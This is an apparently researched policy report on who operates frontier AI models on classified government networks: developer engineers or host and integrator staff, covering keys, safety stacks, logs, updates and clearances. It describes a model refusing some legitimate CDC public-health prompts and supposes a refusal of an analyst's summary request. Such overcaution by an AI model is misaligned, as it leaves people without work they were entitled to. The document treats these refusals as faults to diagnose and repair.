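# Who Should Operate Frontier AI Models Inside Government Facilities: The Developer's Cleared Engineers or the Host's Own Staff

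## The jobs involved in running a model inside a customer's facility

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Most people use such a model over the internet, and its developer, the company that trained it, decides how it runs. Government bodies that handle secrets often cannot send their data outside, so they need a copy of the model's weights inside their own data centres. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere.

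Once the weights arrive, someone has to load them, run the servers, tune the filters, read the logs and install updates. These people may be the developer's employees with security clearances, or they may work for the host, the organisation in whose facility or accredited network the model runs. The choice affects who could steal the model, who could read the government's questions to it, and who could switch it off.

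Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in May 2025 with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, a reasoning model (quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). In late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The longer job of running the model began after the delivery, and it is not public who holds the administrator accounts on Venado.

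The same question now arises across the US military. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes the developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the eight companies will deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". A spokesperson said that some already had contracts and others were still settling the details (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), and the department gave neither dates nor prices. US senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter of 6 July to the defence secretary that Congress and the public still had no meaningful details of the contracts, and asked for their full text (Warren, 2026). Most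 of her ten numbered questions concern surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of suppliers, and she did not ask who would administer the systems.

### Classified networks and clearances

The May agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7). Impact levels are security grades for cloud systems under the Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. IL6 covers information up to the secret level, and IL7 supports "highly restricted data", in the words of Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). IL7 is the looser label, and Breaking Defense calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Oracle doesn't use the term in the list of its government services reported by Edwards (2026)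 in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, which names Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and lists Top Secret and Special Access Programs environments separately.

Many such systems are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks. Google sells a private cloud of this kind, and MongoDB's *Kubernetes Operator on GDC* describes it as one that customers manage without a connection to Google Cloud or the public internet. An AI developer's staff therefore cannot monitor the model, patch it or cut off a customer who misuses it from their own offices. Someone authorized to cross the controlled boundary has to carry anything that enters or leaves, such as new model weights or logs.

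An engineer sent to work on site needs a clearance, which is a government decision that an individual may have access to classified information at a stated level. The company needs a separate facility clearance before the government may give it classified work. Sending even one engineer therefore requires a good deal of organizational support. OpenAI's job advertisement *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* describes an industrial security team that handles personnel security, classified facilities and special programs, with staff who fill security posts designated by the customer.

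A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified material, but the host still decides which accounts and permissions that person gets. Host staff who administer a classified system need clearances too, so the word "cleared" does little to distinguish a developer's engineer from a host's. The two differ in who employs them and which permissions they hold.

### The work from delivery to shutdown

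The first job is carrying in the model's weights. On arrival, the receiving team can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the files with one the developer has signed, which shows whether anyone altered them on the way. In the chip maker NVIDIA's proposed design for running one company's model on another's servers (*Trust & Threat Model*), the developer encrypts the files before they leave, so a thief who takes the drives can't use the files without the key. If the files travel unencrypted, anyone who handles the drives can copy the model.

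Someone must then hold the decryption keys. NVIDIA gives this job to a separate party, the key-release authority, which follows a policy set by the developer. The authority releases a key only after attestation, a check in which the machine shows, through a statement signed by its hardware, that it is running the approved software. Even with no other access, a key holder can stop the model by refusing the key the next time the model has to load, and can read the weights if they also get the encrypted files.

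Administering the servers and accelerators (the graphics processors or similar chips that run the model) ordinarily gives wider access than any other job. The chips compute each answer from the user's text and the model's weights, and they need both in unencrypted form. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet mature enough for models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights and prompts therefore sit decrypted in memory. In a conventional set-up, the party that supplies the machines can read anything in that memory, as the AI developer Cohere acknowledges in its *Security Model*.

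Confidential computing limits the administrator's access. It is a set of hardware features that isolate a chosen program's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and disable the debugging tools an administrator would otherwise use to look inside. The accelerator is separate hardware, so the protection has to cover it and its link to the rest of the machine as well. Even then, the administrator can cut the power, block the network or decline to start the machine, and NVIDIA concedes that the design does not protect against physical attack or side channels (leaks through such things as timing). Cloud platforms also have a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces through which staff can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that it remains available even where operators cannot connect to the machines.

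The next job is running the serving software, which loads the weights onto the accelerators, takes in requests and returns answers. Whoever runs it chooses the model version and the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Someone who can also change its code could make it save every prompt to a file or write out a copy of the weights. Confidential computing only partly protects against this, because attestation shows only that the approved code is running, and the approved code may itself do these things. NVIDIA lists a malicious software image from the developer among the threats that remain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the owner of the data be able to audit what the software does with it. Without such an audit, the customer has to trust the developer.

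The safety stack is the set of classifiers, monitors and filters that run around the model and may log or block requests. Its operator can make the model stricter or more permissive in use without changing the weights. A classifier has to process a prompt to judge it, and a person tuning one will usually want to see the prompts it got wrong, which may be secret in a classified facility.

Logs record who used the model and when, and sometimes the full text of what they typed. Reading them doesn't alter the system, but it can reveal what an intelligence analyst is working on. It is also how anyone would notice misuse by a user or another administrator. In NVIDIA's scheme, the customer decides what the system logs and for how long it keeps them, and the developer gets no access to the operational logs. This protects the customer's secrets but leaves the developer with no independent way to see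 how people use its model.

Updates come in by the same route as the original weights. In the documentation for its air-gapped cloud, Google assigns upgrades and patches to "infrastructure operators", who also set up the hardware and monitor security alerts. An update may replace the weights, the serving code or the filters, so the installer can alter almost anything about how the model behaves. An installer who doesn't apply an update leaves users with the old version and its faults. Under confidential computing, a changed build fails the old attestation check, so the developer must allow the new build in its policy before the key-release authority will release the key.

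Anyone who controls the power, the network or the keys can shut the model down. Removing it is harder, because someone has to erase the weights and every backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may compromise the model's confidentiality however well the running system protects it. A developer can't shut down an air-gapped model remotely unless the installation depends on keys or licences that the developer must renew.

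### What each job allows its holder to do

The table lists these powers for a conventional deployment and notes where confidential computing would change them. The entries on servers and keys follow work by NVIDIA and by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The entries on the safety stack, logs and updates are mostly inferences from how such software works, and an actual contract could divide these powers differently.

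| Job | Read the weights | Read users' prompts | Change behaviour | Stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying in and verifying weights | Yes, if the files are unencrypted | No | Yes, by accepting altered files | Can delay or refuse installation |
| Holding decryption keys | Yes, with a copy of the encrypted files | Only if the keys also protect prompts or logs | Only by approving different software | Yes, when the model next has to load |
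| Administering servers and accelerators | Yes, unless confidential computing seals the memory | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, unless attestation blocks the altered software | Yes |
| Running the serving software | Yes, if the holder can change the code | Yes, if the holder can change the code or its logging | Yes | Yes |
| Running the safety stack | Not normally | Usually, at least the flagged ones | Yes, by changing what gets through | In part, by blocking requests |
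| Reading logs | No | Yes, if the logs keep the text | No | No |
| Installing updates | Yes, if the holder handles unencrypted files | Indirectly, by installing code that records them | Yes | Yes, with a faulty update |
| Shutting down | No | No | No | Yes |

One person may well do several of these eight jobs, partly because the powers that come with them overlap. An administrator with full rights over an unprotected server can read the memory, edit the filters and open the logs stored there, whatever their job description. A secure site may also have only a few people with both the clearance and the skill, and someone has to cover nights and leave. Google cautions that organisations define these roles differently and that several roles may share a task.

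Software can enforce a finer division. Google's *Predefined role descriptions*, written for the portable version of its air-gapped cloud, lists separate roles for monitoring the storage, debugging it and changing its secret keys. Another role, Security Admin, can create and delete permissions within the infrastructure cluster but has no access to the resources of the organisation or its projects. That limit is sensible, but a person who writes permissions for others can often write them for himself, unless a colleague has to approve the change. An organisation chart is weak evidence of who can do what. The list of live permissions would be much better, but no government publishes one for these systems.

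### Who employs the people who do the work

These staff may work for the developer, the government, an integrator or a cloud provider. An integrator is a contractor that builds the model into the customer's systems and often runs the platform that serves it. Palantir is the best-known example. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic's Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Oracle, a cloud provider, operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, by its own count in Edwards.

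The eight companies in the May announcement do different jobs. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC that they included open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, but someone else may operate its air-gapped cloud, since Google's *Shared responsibility model* treats the operator as a party distinct from Google, whose extra duties depend on the customer's contract.

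The phrase "the host's own staff" is also ambiguous, because those staff are often contractors rather than civil servants or soldiers. The federal government owns Los Alamos, but Triad National Security LLC, a partnership of the University of California, Battelle and Texas A&M, runs it, according to The Drey Dossier's *Genesis Mission*. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company also planned to work with Microsoft on the Venado deployment. One model on one machine therefore involves a developer, a cloud company and a laboratory contractor, with researchers from three laboratories as users. If a Triad employee administers the model, the host's staff are running it, possibly without any government employee involved.

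### Advising, customising and operating

Press reports of "OpenAI engineers at the Pentagon" or "Anthropic staff on classified networks" can refer to three quite different roles.

Some of these people are advisers. When OpenAI announced its work with the national laboratories in January 2025, it promised that cleared researchers would offer "careful and selective review of use cases and consultations on AI safety", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. An adviser may learn secrets in conversation but does not need a password to the servers.

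Other people customise the model by building applications on top of it, writing its standing instructions, or training it further on the customer's material. A developer can also make a version for a whole class of customers, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models, which it says it built on feedback from government customers. NVIDIA lets the application developer handle prompts and access rules but withholds the weights and the model developer's keys. Further training is more delicate because it produces new weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that adapts a base model with its own data may count as the owner of the result.

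The operator is whoever holds the permissions needed to run, change or stop the deployed model, whatever their job title. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, who would work at customers' sites, lists an active TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret, with access to specially protected intelligence) and up to 50 per cent travel. The engineer would guide customers, build new applications, and see deployments through from first prototype to stable production, with systems "spanning infrastructure through applications". These duties include advising and customising, and could include operating, but OpenAI does not state which permissions the engineer would hold on a customer's classified network. A similar title can also mean a different profession. For its *Forward Deployed Security Engineer*, OpenAI seeks experience in building secure infrastructure and monitoring for insider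 threats. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the department provides for cleared engineers from the company, but that alone does not establish that they would operate the model.

### Three tests for comparing the arrangements

Insider exposure is the chance that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages what they can access. It depends on how many people hold the powers in the table and how many of those powers each person holds. It also depends on who employs them, because the developer and the host start with different secrets. A developer's engineer who becomes an administrator on site may be able to see government prompts, while a host administrator may be able to see the developer's weights.

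Accountability concerns who answers for a failure. If a filter update blocked an urgent query, or a copy of the weights turned up abroad, investigators would need to know who held the relevant permission, whether the logs can prove it, and what each employer had promised in the contract. The contracts for the May agreements are not public, so much of the argument about accountability has to rely on general rules and the few terms that companies have released.

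Customer sovereignty is the customer's ability to use, inspect, change and keep running the model without the developer's consent or presence. The department learned its importance in 2026, when it clashed with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude and began replacing the model. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the department's earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace any one of them, but does not determine who can change or stop the remaining models.

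## How developers' own cleared engineers work on site

Before a developer's engineers can work on a classified network, the government or a company that already holds a clearance has to sponsor the developer. A security agency then clears both the developer and the individual engineers, and the host decides whether to admit each engineer and what that engineer's account can do.

### From sponsorship to an account

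*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), does not allow a company to apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and may do so once the company needs classified information to take part in a contract, even while it is still bidding. An integrator such as Palantir could therefore sponsor an AI developer.

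For defence work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually examines the company. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for employers on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, DCSA looks more at who owns and controls the company than at its buildings. The company must be organised and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Foreign owners must not have so much influence that DCSA considers the company's access to classified information inconsistent with the national interest. The company also needs a senior manager, a security officer and an insider-threat official, all with clearances.

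Jones adds that an investor with a veto on the board may count as a key manager, whom DCSA must either clear or agree to exclude from classified information. Large AI developers have raised money from many investors, so tracing who controls them could take longer than it does for a small defence supplier. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and already returns 67 per cent of them as incomplete. Jones lists the ownership chart first among the causes.

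A developer with a facility clearance still needs separate approval to keep classified material in its own offices. That approval is unnecessary for engineers who work only on the host's premises, but it is required for a safety researcher to study classified prompts at the developer's headquarters.

The engineer needs a personal clearance too. The company can sometimes start that process before its own clearance is granted, but the engineer gets no access until both have been granted. Under a presidential order quoted in *Can You Get a Security Clearance Without a Job Offer?*, eligibility generally depends on a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". A developer would therefore struggle to get a large reserve of engineers cleared.

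A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (the SCI in OpenAI's job advertisement), special access programs, or Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. Separate authorities grant that access. These extra steps matter at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and at Los Alamos, and they can be slow. At a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, industry member LaToya Coleman complained that problems with SCI nominations in the military departments had gone unresolved for more than a year, according to the official report, NISPPAC (2026).

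Under a regulation that FindLaw reproduces, an engineer on a government site follows the host's security rules, while the developer remains responsible for security oversight of its employee. The host's administrators create the engineer's account, and outsiders rarely learn which permissions it has. Companies are not allowed to use a facility clearance in their advertising, but they may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, which is probably one reason job advertisements make up so much of the public evidence.

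### How long clearance takes

DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War in the company's favour on 27 August. That wait may not be typical. Jones could find no official average, and quotes DCSA's answer that it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables".

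For individuals DCSA does give averages. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported the figures that the agency presented at a later meeting of the same advisory committee. They cover first clearances for contractors' employees, in days:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

Adjudication, in which officials weigh what the investigators found and decide, now takes longer than the investigation itself.

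The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), an official review of government vetting, gives a much shorter figure of 60 days for Top Secret cases. That figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which DCSA's new 97-day average includes. If both figures described the same group of people, the slowest tenth would wait more than 400 days for the investigation alone. This is only a rough guide because the groups differ somewhat. Still, a developer with one or two candidates for a post should worry about the slow cases as well as the average.

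The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found inaccuracies in the official statistics for the third quarter of fiscal 2024, including a calculation error by DCSA. It also found that the statistics left out some time in the initiation phase. Demand is rising too. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year.

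A developer can avoid most of the wait by hiring someone who already holds a clearance. DCSA takes about two days to accept a previously vetted person who moves within the department, although access to a new compartment or special program may take longer. OpenAI requires an active TS/SCI clearance in its advertisement for government engineers, which fits this approach. The council estimates, from incomplete agency returns, that about 80 per cent of people in vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, but this does not necessarily give them access to a Top Secret system.

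### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

The best public description of developer staff on a classified network is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company published it on 28 February 2026, the day after reaching the agreement, and added to the text on 2 March.

The deployment is cloud-only, so the model runs in data centres and not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safety stack and will not supply a version of the model without guardrails. It says that running and updating the classifiers will allow it to verify for itself that the department respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Cleared "forward-deployed" engineers from OpenAI will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers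 "in the loop". (Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their developers intend.)

The additions of 2 March were contract language against domestic surveillance and an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither these additions nor the department's plan for a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own officials changed the staffing terms.

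OpenAI quotes the contract on permitted uses but describes the staffing only in its own words, so outsiders can't tell whether the department has promised to admit OpenAI's engineers or could remove them and keep using the model. OpenAI also doesn't say how many engineers there will be or where they will work. In a cloud deployment, they could work beside military users, far from the servers.

OpenAI's promise to run and update the classifiers is the clearest sign that its staff hold some operator permissions. If the network is air-gapped, somebody has to install each new classifier from inside it, and OpenAI's cleared engineers are the obvious candidates. But host staff could also install files that OpenAI sends them, in which case OpenAI would decide what the safety stack contains without having an account on the system. OpenAI doesn't say which method it uses or who administers the underlying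 servers. In a cloud deployment, the cloud provider usually administers them, so OpenAI's engineers may be able to change the classifiers without being able to restart a machine or read its memory.

The phrase "in the loop" is also vague. In debates about autonomous weapons, it usually means that a person must approve each action. OpenAI's researchers could hardly do that for every request if many people used the system. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, passed a million users within two months. Even a small fraction of that number would produce more prompts than a research team could read one by one. The researchers more likely look at samples or flagged cases and adjust the classifiers afterwards. OpenAI says only that they will "help improve systems over time".

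OpenAI also doesn't say who may overrule whom. Suppose a classifier blocks an urgent request and an officer asks the engineer on duty to let it through. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safety stack, so the engineer could presumably refuse, and OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its terms. The company describes no step between refusing a request and ending the contract, such as an appeal by either side to a named official or a time limit for a decision. People also disagree about whether these engineers could detect a forbidden use at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.

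### Anthropic's reported engineers at the NSA

The evidence that Anthropic's staff work inside the NSA is much weaker. In the first week of June 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had about six forward-deployed engineers there, helping the agency use Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic has released only to selected organisations. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). These sources thought the model would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China or Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from TechCrunch.

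Even in the newspaper's version, it is unclear what the engineers do. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, they help staff use Mythos and customise it for "specialized applications", but the sources did not know whether they assisted in active operations. Small Wars Journal, in a notice headed *Financial Times* (2026), describes their task as to "operationalize" the model, which could mean anything from training users to running servers. These accounts all derive from the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another. An engineer needs some access to a system to customise a model on it, but that access might not include an administrator's account or the power to shut the model down.

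Evidence from Anthropic's lawsuit suggests a limited role. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's part in deploying models on the department's systems was "limited to providing the model". The company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. The NSA is part of the department, but the court's finding and the newspaper's report are compatible if the engineers advise and customise while NSA staff hold the operator permissions. Alternatively, the evidence behind the finding may not have covered the NSA's use of Mythos.

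The report, if accurate, is some evidence of demand for these engineers. The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March and was removing its products. According to Paganini, the NSA arrangement depended on an explicit exemption from the ban. An agency that makes this effort presumably thinks it would get less out of the model alone.

### OpenAI at Los Alamos

OpenAI's 2025 deployment at Los Alamos is easier to confirm because both parties announced it, but they described it differently. In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would "deploy" one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory described a partnership with OpenAI "to install" the models. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI's models for national security research* describes the laboratory as installing the models, but a photo caption describes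 OpenAI as implementing them. OpenAI later wrote that it "has deployed" them.

Press officers probably did not choose these verbs to record who typed the commands. The best-established public fact about the installation is still Keating's report of the delivery in May 2025. In the roughly three months before the laboratory announced that o3 was running, somebody had to copy the files, set up the serving software on Venado's NVIDIA chips and test the result. OpenAI's engineers would have been well suited to setting up the software, and the laboratory's staff knew Venado.

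The laboratory is more likely than the developer to run the system day to day. Venado had been at Los Alamos since 2024, and laboratory staff had moved it to a classified network earlier in 2025. Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. Its existing administrators presumably kept their jobs when the model arrived, and they probably had little reason to give a visiting company control of the whole computer. This is an inference, and it leaves open who maintains the software that serves o3.

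The advisory role OpenAI announced for its cleared researchers did not require an account on Venado, though they might still have needed access to Restricted Data if they reviewed uses involving warhead design. Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model needs its developer's engineers to operate it day to day.

### The value of expertise and the cost of supplying it

The strongest practical reason to have developer staff on site is that they know the model. When answers slow down or the system starts to refuse harmless requests, the cause may lie in the serving software, the standing instructions, a classifier or the model itself. An engineer who has worked on all of these should find it sooner than an administrator who knows them only from the manual. The developer's specialists could examine logs from an ordinary network remotely, but on an air-gapped network, host staff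 would have to remove the secrets from the logs, take them out of the facility and wait for a reply. A cleared engineer on site with the right permissions can look at the original prompts the same day.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a fault of this kind from 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's commercial model instead of one built for government, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The developer's knowledge evidently mattered, but Anthropic could supply it through partners, on an unclassified system. Having an engineer on site helps most where the air gap makes such remote help slow or impossible.

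Engineers on site are also limited in what they can repair. They can adjust the standing instructions, the filters and the serving software, but a fault in the weights usually has to go back to the developer's headquarters, unless the site has the chips and people to do further training. Anthropic explained in its evidence to the court that it cannot update a Claude model like conventional software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. When a fault does go back to headquarters, the engineer may be unable to tell uncleared colleagues there which prompts exposed it.

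A week has 168 hours, so filling one post day and night takes just over four people working 40 hours each, and at least five after allowing for leave and illness. A team of six, the size reported at the NSA, could keep one such post filled at one site. If the host accepts engineers during office hours and on call at night, it needs fewer people but loses some of the speed that justified having them.

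The cost of staffing rises with the number of separate sites. OpenAI's cloud-only policy limits this cost, because one team can look after a model that serves users at many bases. A developer that installed copies in a dozen isolated facilities would need a dozen teams, or engineers who travelled between sites and were absent from most of them at any moment. OpenAI's advertisement for government engineers lists travel of up to 50 per cent, which suggests that the company expects at least some of them to work this way.

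People who are both cleared and expert are hard to find. Someone who already holds a clearance can start quickly, but is more likely to understand military networks than frontier models. A model specialist without a clearance will wait about eight months on average for Top Secret. Many specialists can't apply at all, because clearances generally go only to US citizens and AI companies recruit worldwide. If the developer hires cleared newcomers and trains them, expertise becomes a much weaker argument for using its staff, since it could train the host's staff in the same way. The argument is strongest for the few engineers who built the system, but they are the people a developer can least spare for work at a secure facility.

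A small team is also easily disrupted. The government now checks cleared people's records continuously, and an automated alert may need an investigator to resolve it. The number of alerts awaiting an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, the Performance Accountability Council reports. At the meeting that ClearanceJobs covered, industry representatives told DCSA that people with an open alert often keep their current jobs, but the alert can stop them from moving to a new contract or special program. The only suitable replacement for a departing engineer may therefore be unable to start.

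A host can also lose the developer's whole team at once. If DCSA invalidates the developer's facility clearance, the company can continue existing classified work only if the government customer agrees. If DCSA revokes it, the regulation in eCFR requires the company to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed, and its engineers can no longer work on the system. A host that had relied on them to run the model would then have to find replacements who had never operated it. The host can reduce that risk by having its own staff work alongside the developer's engineers from the start and by insisting on written procedures for routine tasks. It would then need the developer's engineers mainly for installation, major updates and faults that nobody else on site can explain.

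## How government and integrator staff run the models

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, is the clearest public case of a frontier model run by people outside the developer. Most of the evidence comes from the lawsuit over the supply chain designation. Officials had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company responded with declarations from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, describing how the department receives and runs the model.

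### Claude Gov on other companies' platforms

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025, also through partners' platforms. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government. Ramasamy gave the example of "air-gapped, classified cloud systems operated by third-party defense contractors". The operators of such a system may all be contractors.

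Anthropic's staff have no access to the running system and cannot monitor it through its safeguards. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a limited monitor records a risk score for each prompt. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that this monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. The partner or the department presumably can see them, but the court did not record who reads them or what happens when a prompt scores high.

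Anthropic's limits on use therefore depend on a contract. By January 2026, the policy the platform partners had accepted allowed them to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot technically enforce those two limits or directly see how the department uses the model, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

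One episode suggests that Anthropic could see little of how its model was used. After US forces reportedly used Claude through Palantir in a raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether they had done so. With access to the usage logs, the company would not have needed to ask. According to Scientific American, the question caused alarm at the Pentagon, although Anthropic disputed that the executive meant to signal disapproval of any operation.

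Ramasamy's account comes from a company with an obvious interest in showing that it lacked control. But the department had the chance to contradict him and did not. Emil Michael filed a further declaration that did not address these points. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that he was not aware of anyone in the department who knew of a way for Anthropic to change its products without consent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in a separate appeal in Washington the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, though the government won that case on other grounds. The evidence that Anthropic lacks access is therefore fairly strong, but there is much less evidence about the host, because neither side had to show how many contractor employees administer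 the system or which permissions they hold.

### An update, from release to installation

The officials who recommended the designation cited Anthropic's "ability and necessity to continuously update" its product. But a new Claude model has to replace the old one entirely, so each update is a separate delivery that the host can accept or decline.

Anthropic hands the new weights to the department or its prime contractor, and someone carries them across the boundary and verifies them. The new model is now inside the facility, but no analyst can use it yet.

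Outside cloud providers and the department next run security tests and their own evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback and requests. For example, if the new model summarises long reports better than the old one but refuses more questions about explosives, the testers can tell Anthropic, and the department can withhold approval until Anthropic answers.

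The government relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own legal argument, which gives this part of his account some support from the other side. The length of the tests and the pass mark, if there is one, are not public. Because such tests sample a model's behaviour, they can easily miss a fault that only rare prompts expose.

After approval, the host's staff install the model. The court record does not cover this stage, so this description follows well-known good practice for large models. The staff load the new weights on spare accelerators while the old model continues to serve users. They rerun a set of test questions on the actual machines, because a mistake in the serving software can make a sound model give bad answers. They also revise the standing instructions, since a new model may respond differently to the same words. Then they move a small group of users to the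 new model, watch for complaints, and move the rest. They keep the old weights until they are confident they won't need to switch back.

A site without enough spare accelerators to hold both the old and new models has to stop the old one before it starts the new one. Its staff will probably do this on a quiet night, and any mistake during the switch leaves the service down. Spare hardware may matter more to a smooth update than who employs the person installing it.

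This procedure gives the host control over when models are replaced. Nobody at Anthropic can, on the evening before an operation, replace a model that analysts depend on. But every new version has to go through the same tests before anyone on the classified network can use it, so those users will tend to have an older model than commercial customers and will have to work with its known faults for longer.

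The integrator can quickly fix faults in the platform around the model, but not faults in the model's weights. If Palantir, for example, corrects the software analysts use to reach Claude, its staff can test and install the correction without waiting for Anthropic to retrain the model.

### A fault, from the first complaint to the repair

No public account follows a real fault in Claude Gov from beginning to end, but the known limits on access make it possible to work out what would have to happen.

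If an analyst on a classified network asks for a summary of captured documents about homemade drones and the model refuses, the host's staff will probably first learn of it from the analyst's complaint. The monitor may have given the prompt a high risk score, but it cannot block anything, so the staff can rule it out as the cause. The remaining possible causes are the model's training, the standing instructions, and any filter the integrator has added.

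The staff can use a test copy of the system to find out why a model refuses a request. They send the same prompt several times, because a model can answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Then they remove the integrator's filter and try again, and then do the same with the standing instructions. If the model still refuses, the likely cause is its training.

The timing of the fault can also help staff find its cause. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, so the weights are unlikely to be why a request that worked on Monday fails on Thursday. The staff should first check what somebody changed in between, such as a software patch, a new instruction or a different collection of documents. A good systems administrator can do this without knowing how the model was trained.

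If a badly worded instruction caused the refusal, the host can correct it the same day. If the cause lies in the weights, Anthropic has to help without seeing the prompt. The staff have to write an unclassified substitute, perhaps with published news articles in place of the captured documents, and confirm that it produces the same refusal. They can add the model's version, its settings and the share of attempts that failed. An authorised reviewer then has to check that the package reveals no secrets before it leaves the network.

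The substitute can work well because Anthropic has its own copy of the weights, so its engineers can run the substitute at headquarters, see the refusal and test fixes. The method fails when the fault depends on the secret material, such as an unusual code name or a particular 300-page file. A cleared engineer from the developer would then have to visit, or the host would have to send the original to a developer's office approved to hold it.

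The simplest remedy Anthropic could send is advice, such as better wording for the standing instructions, which the host's staff can review and enter themselves. A remedy that requires new model weights has to go through the full testing procedure, and the analyst will need a workaround in the meantime. When the problem is a refusal, the workaround may be to use another model on the same platform, if the host has one.

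### The refusals at the CDC

The 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were easier to investigate because the agency's system was unclassified, so nobody had to invent substitutes for secret prompts.

The repair still took time. Anthropic says it "worked promptly" once it became aware of the problem, but in emails to the department during contract talks the following winter, it described the issue as "now almost resolved". The court didn't establish when the refusals began, so the total delay is unknown. The court also found no sign that the agency suspected malice or carelessness, or was unhappy with the outcome.

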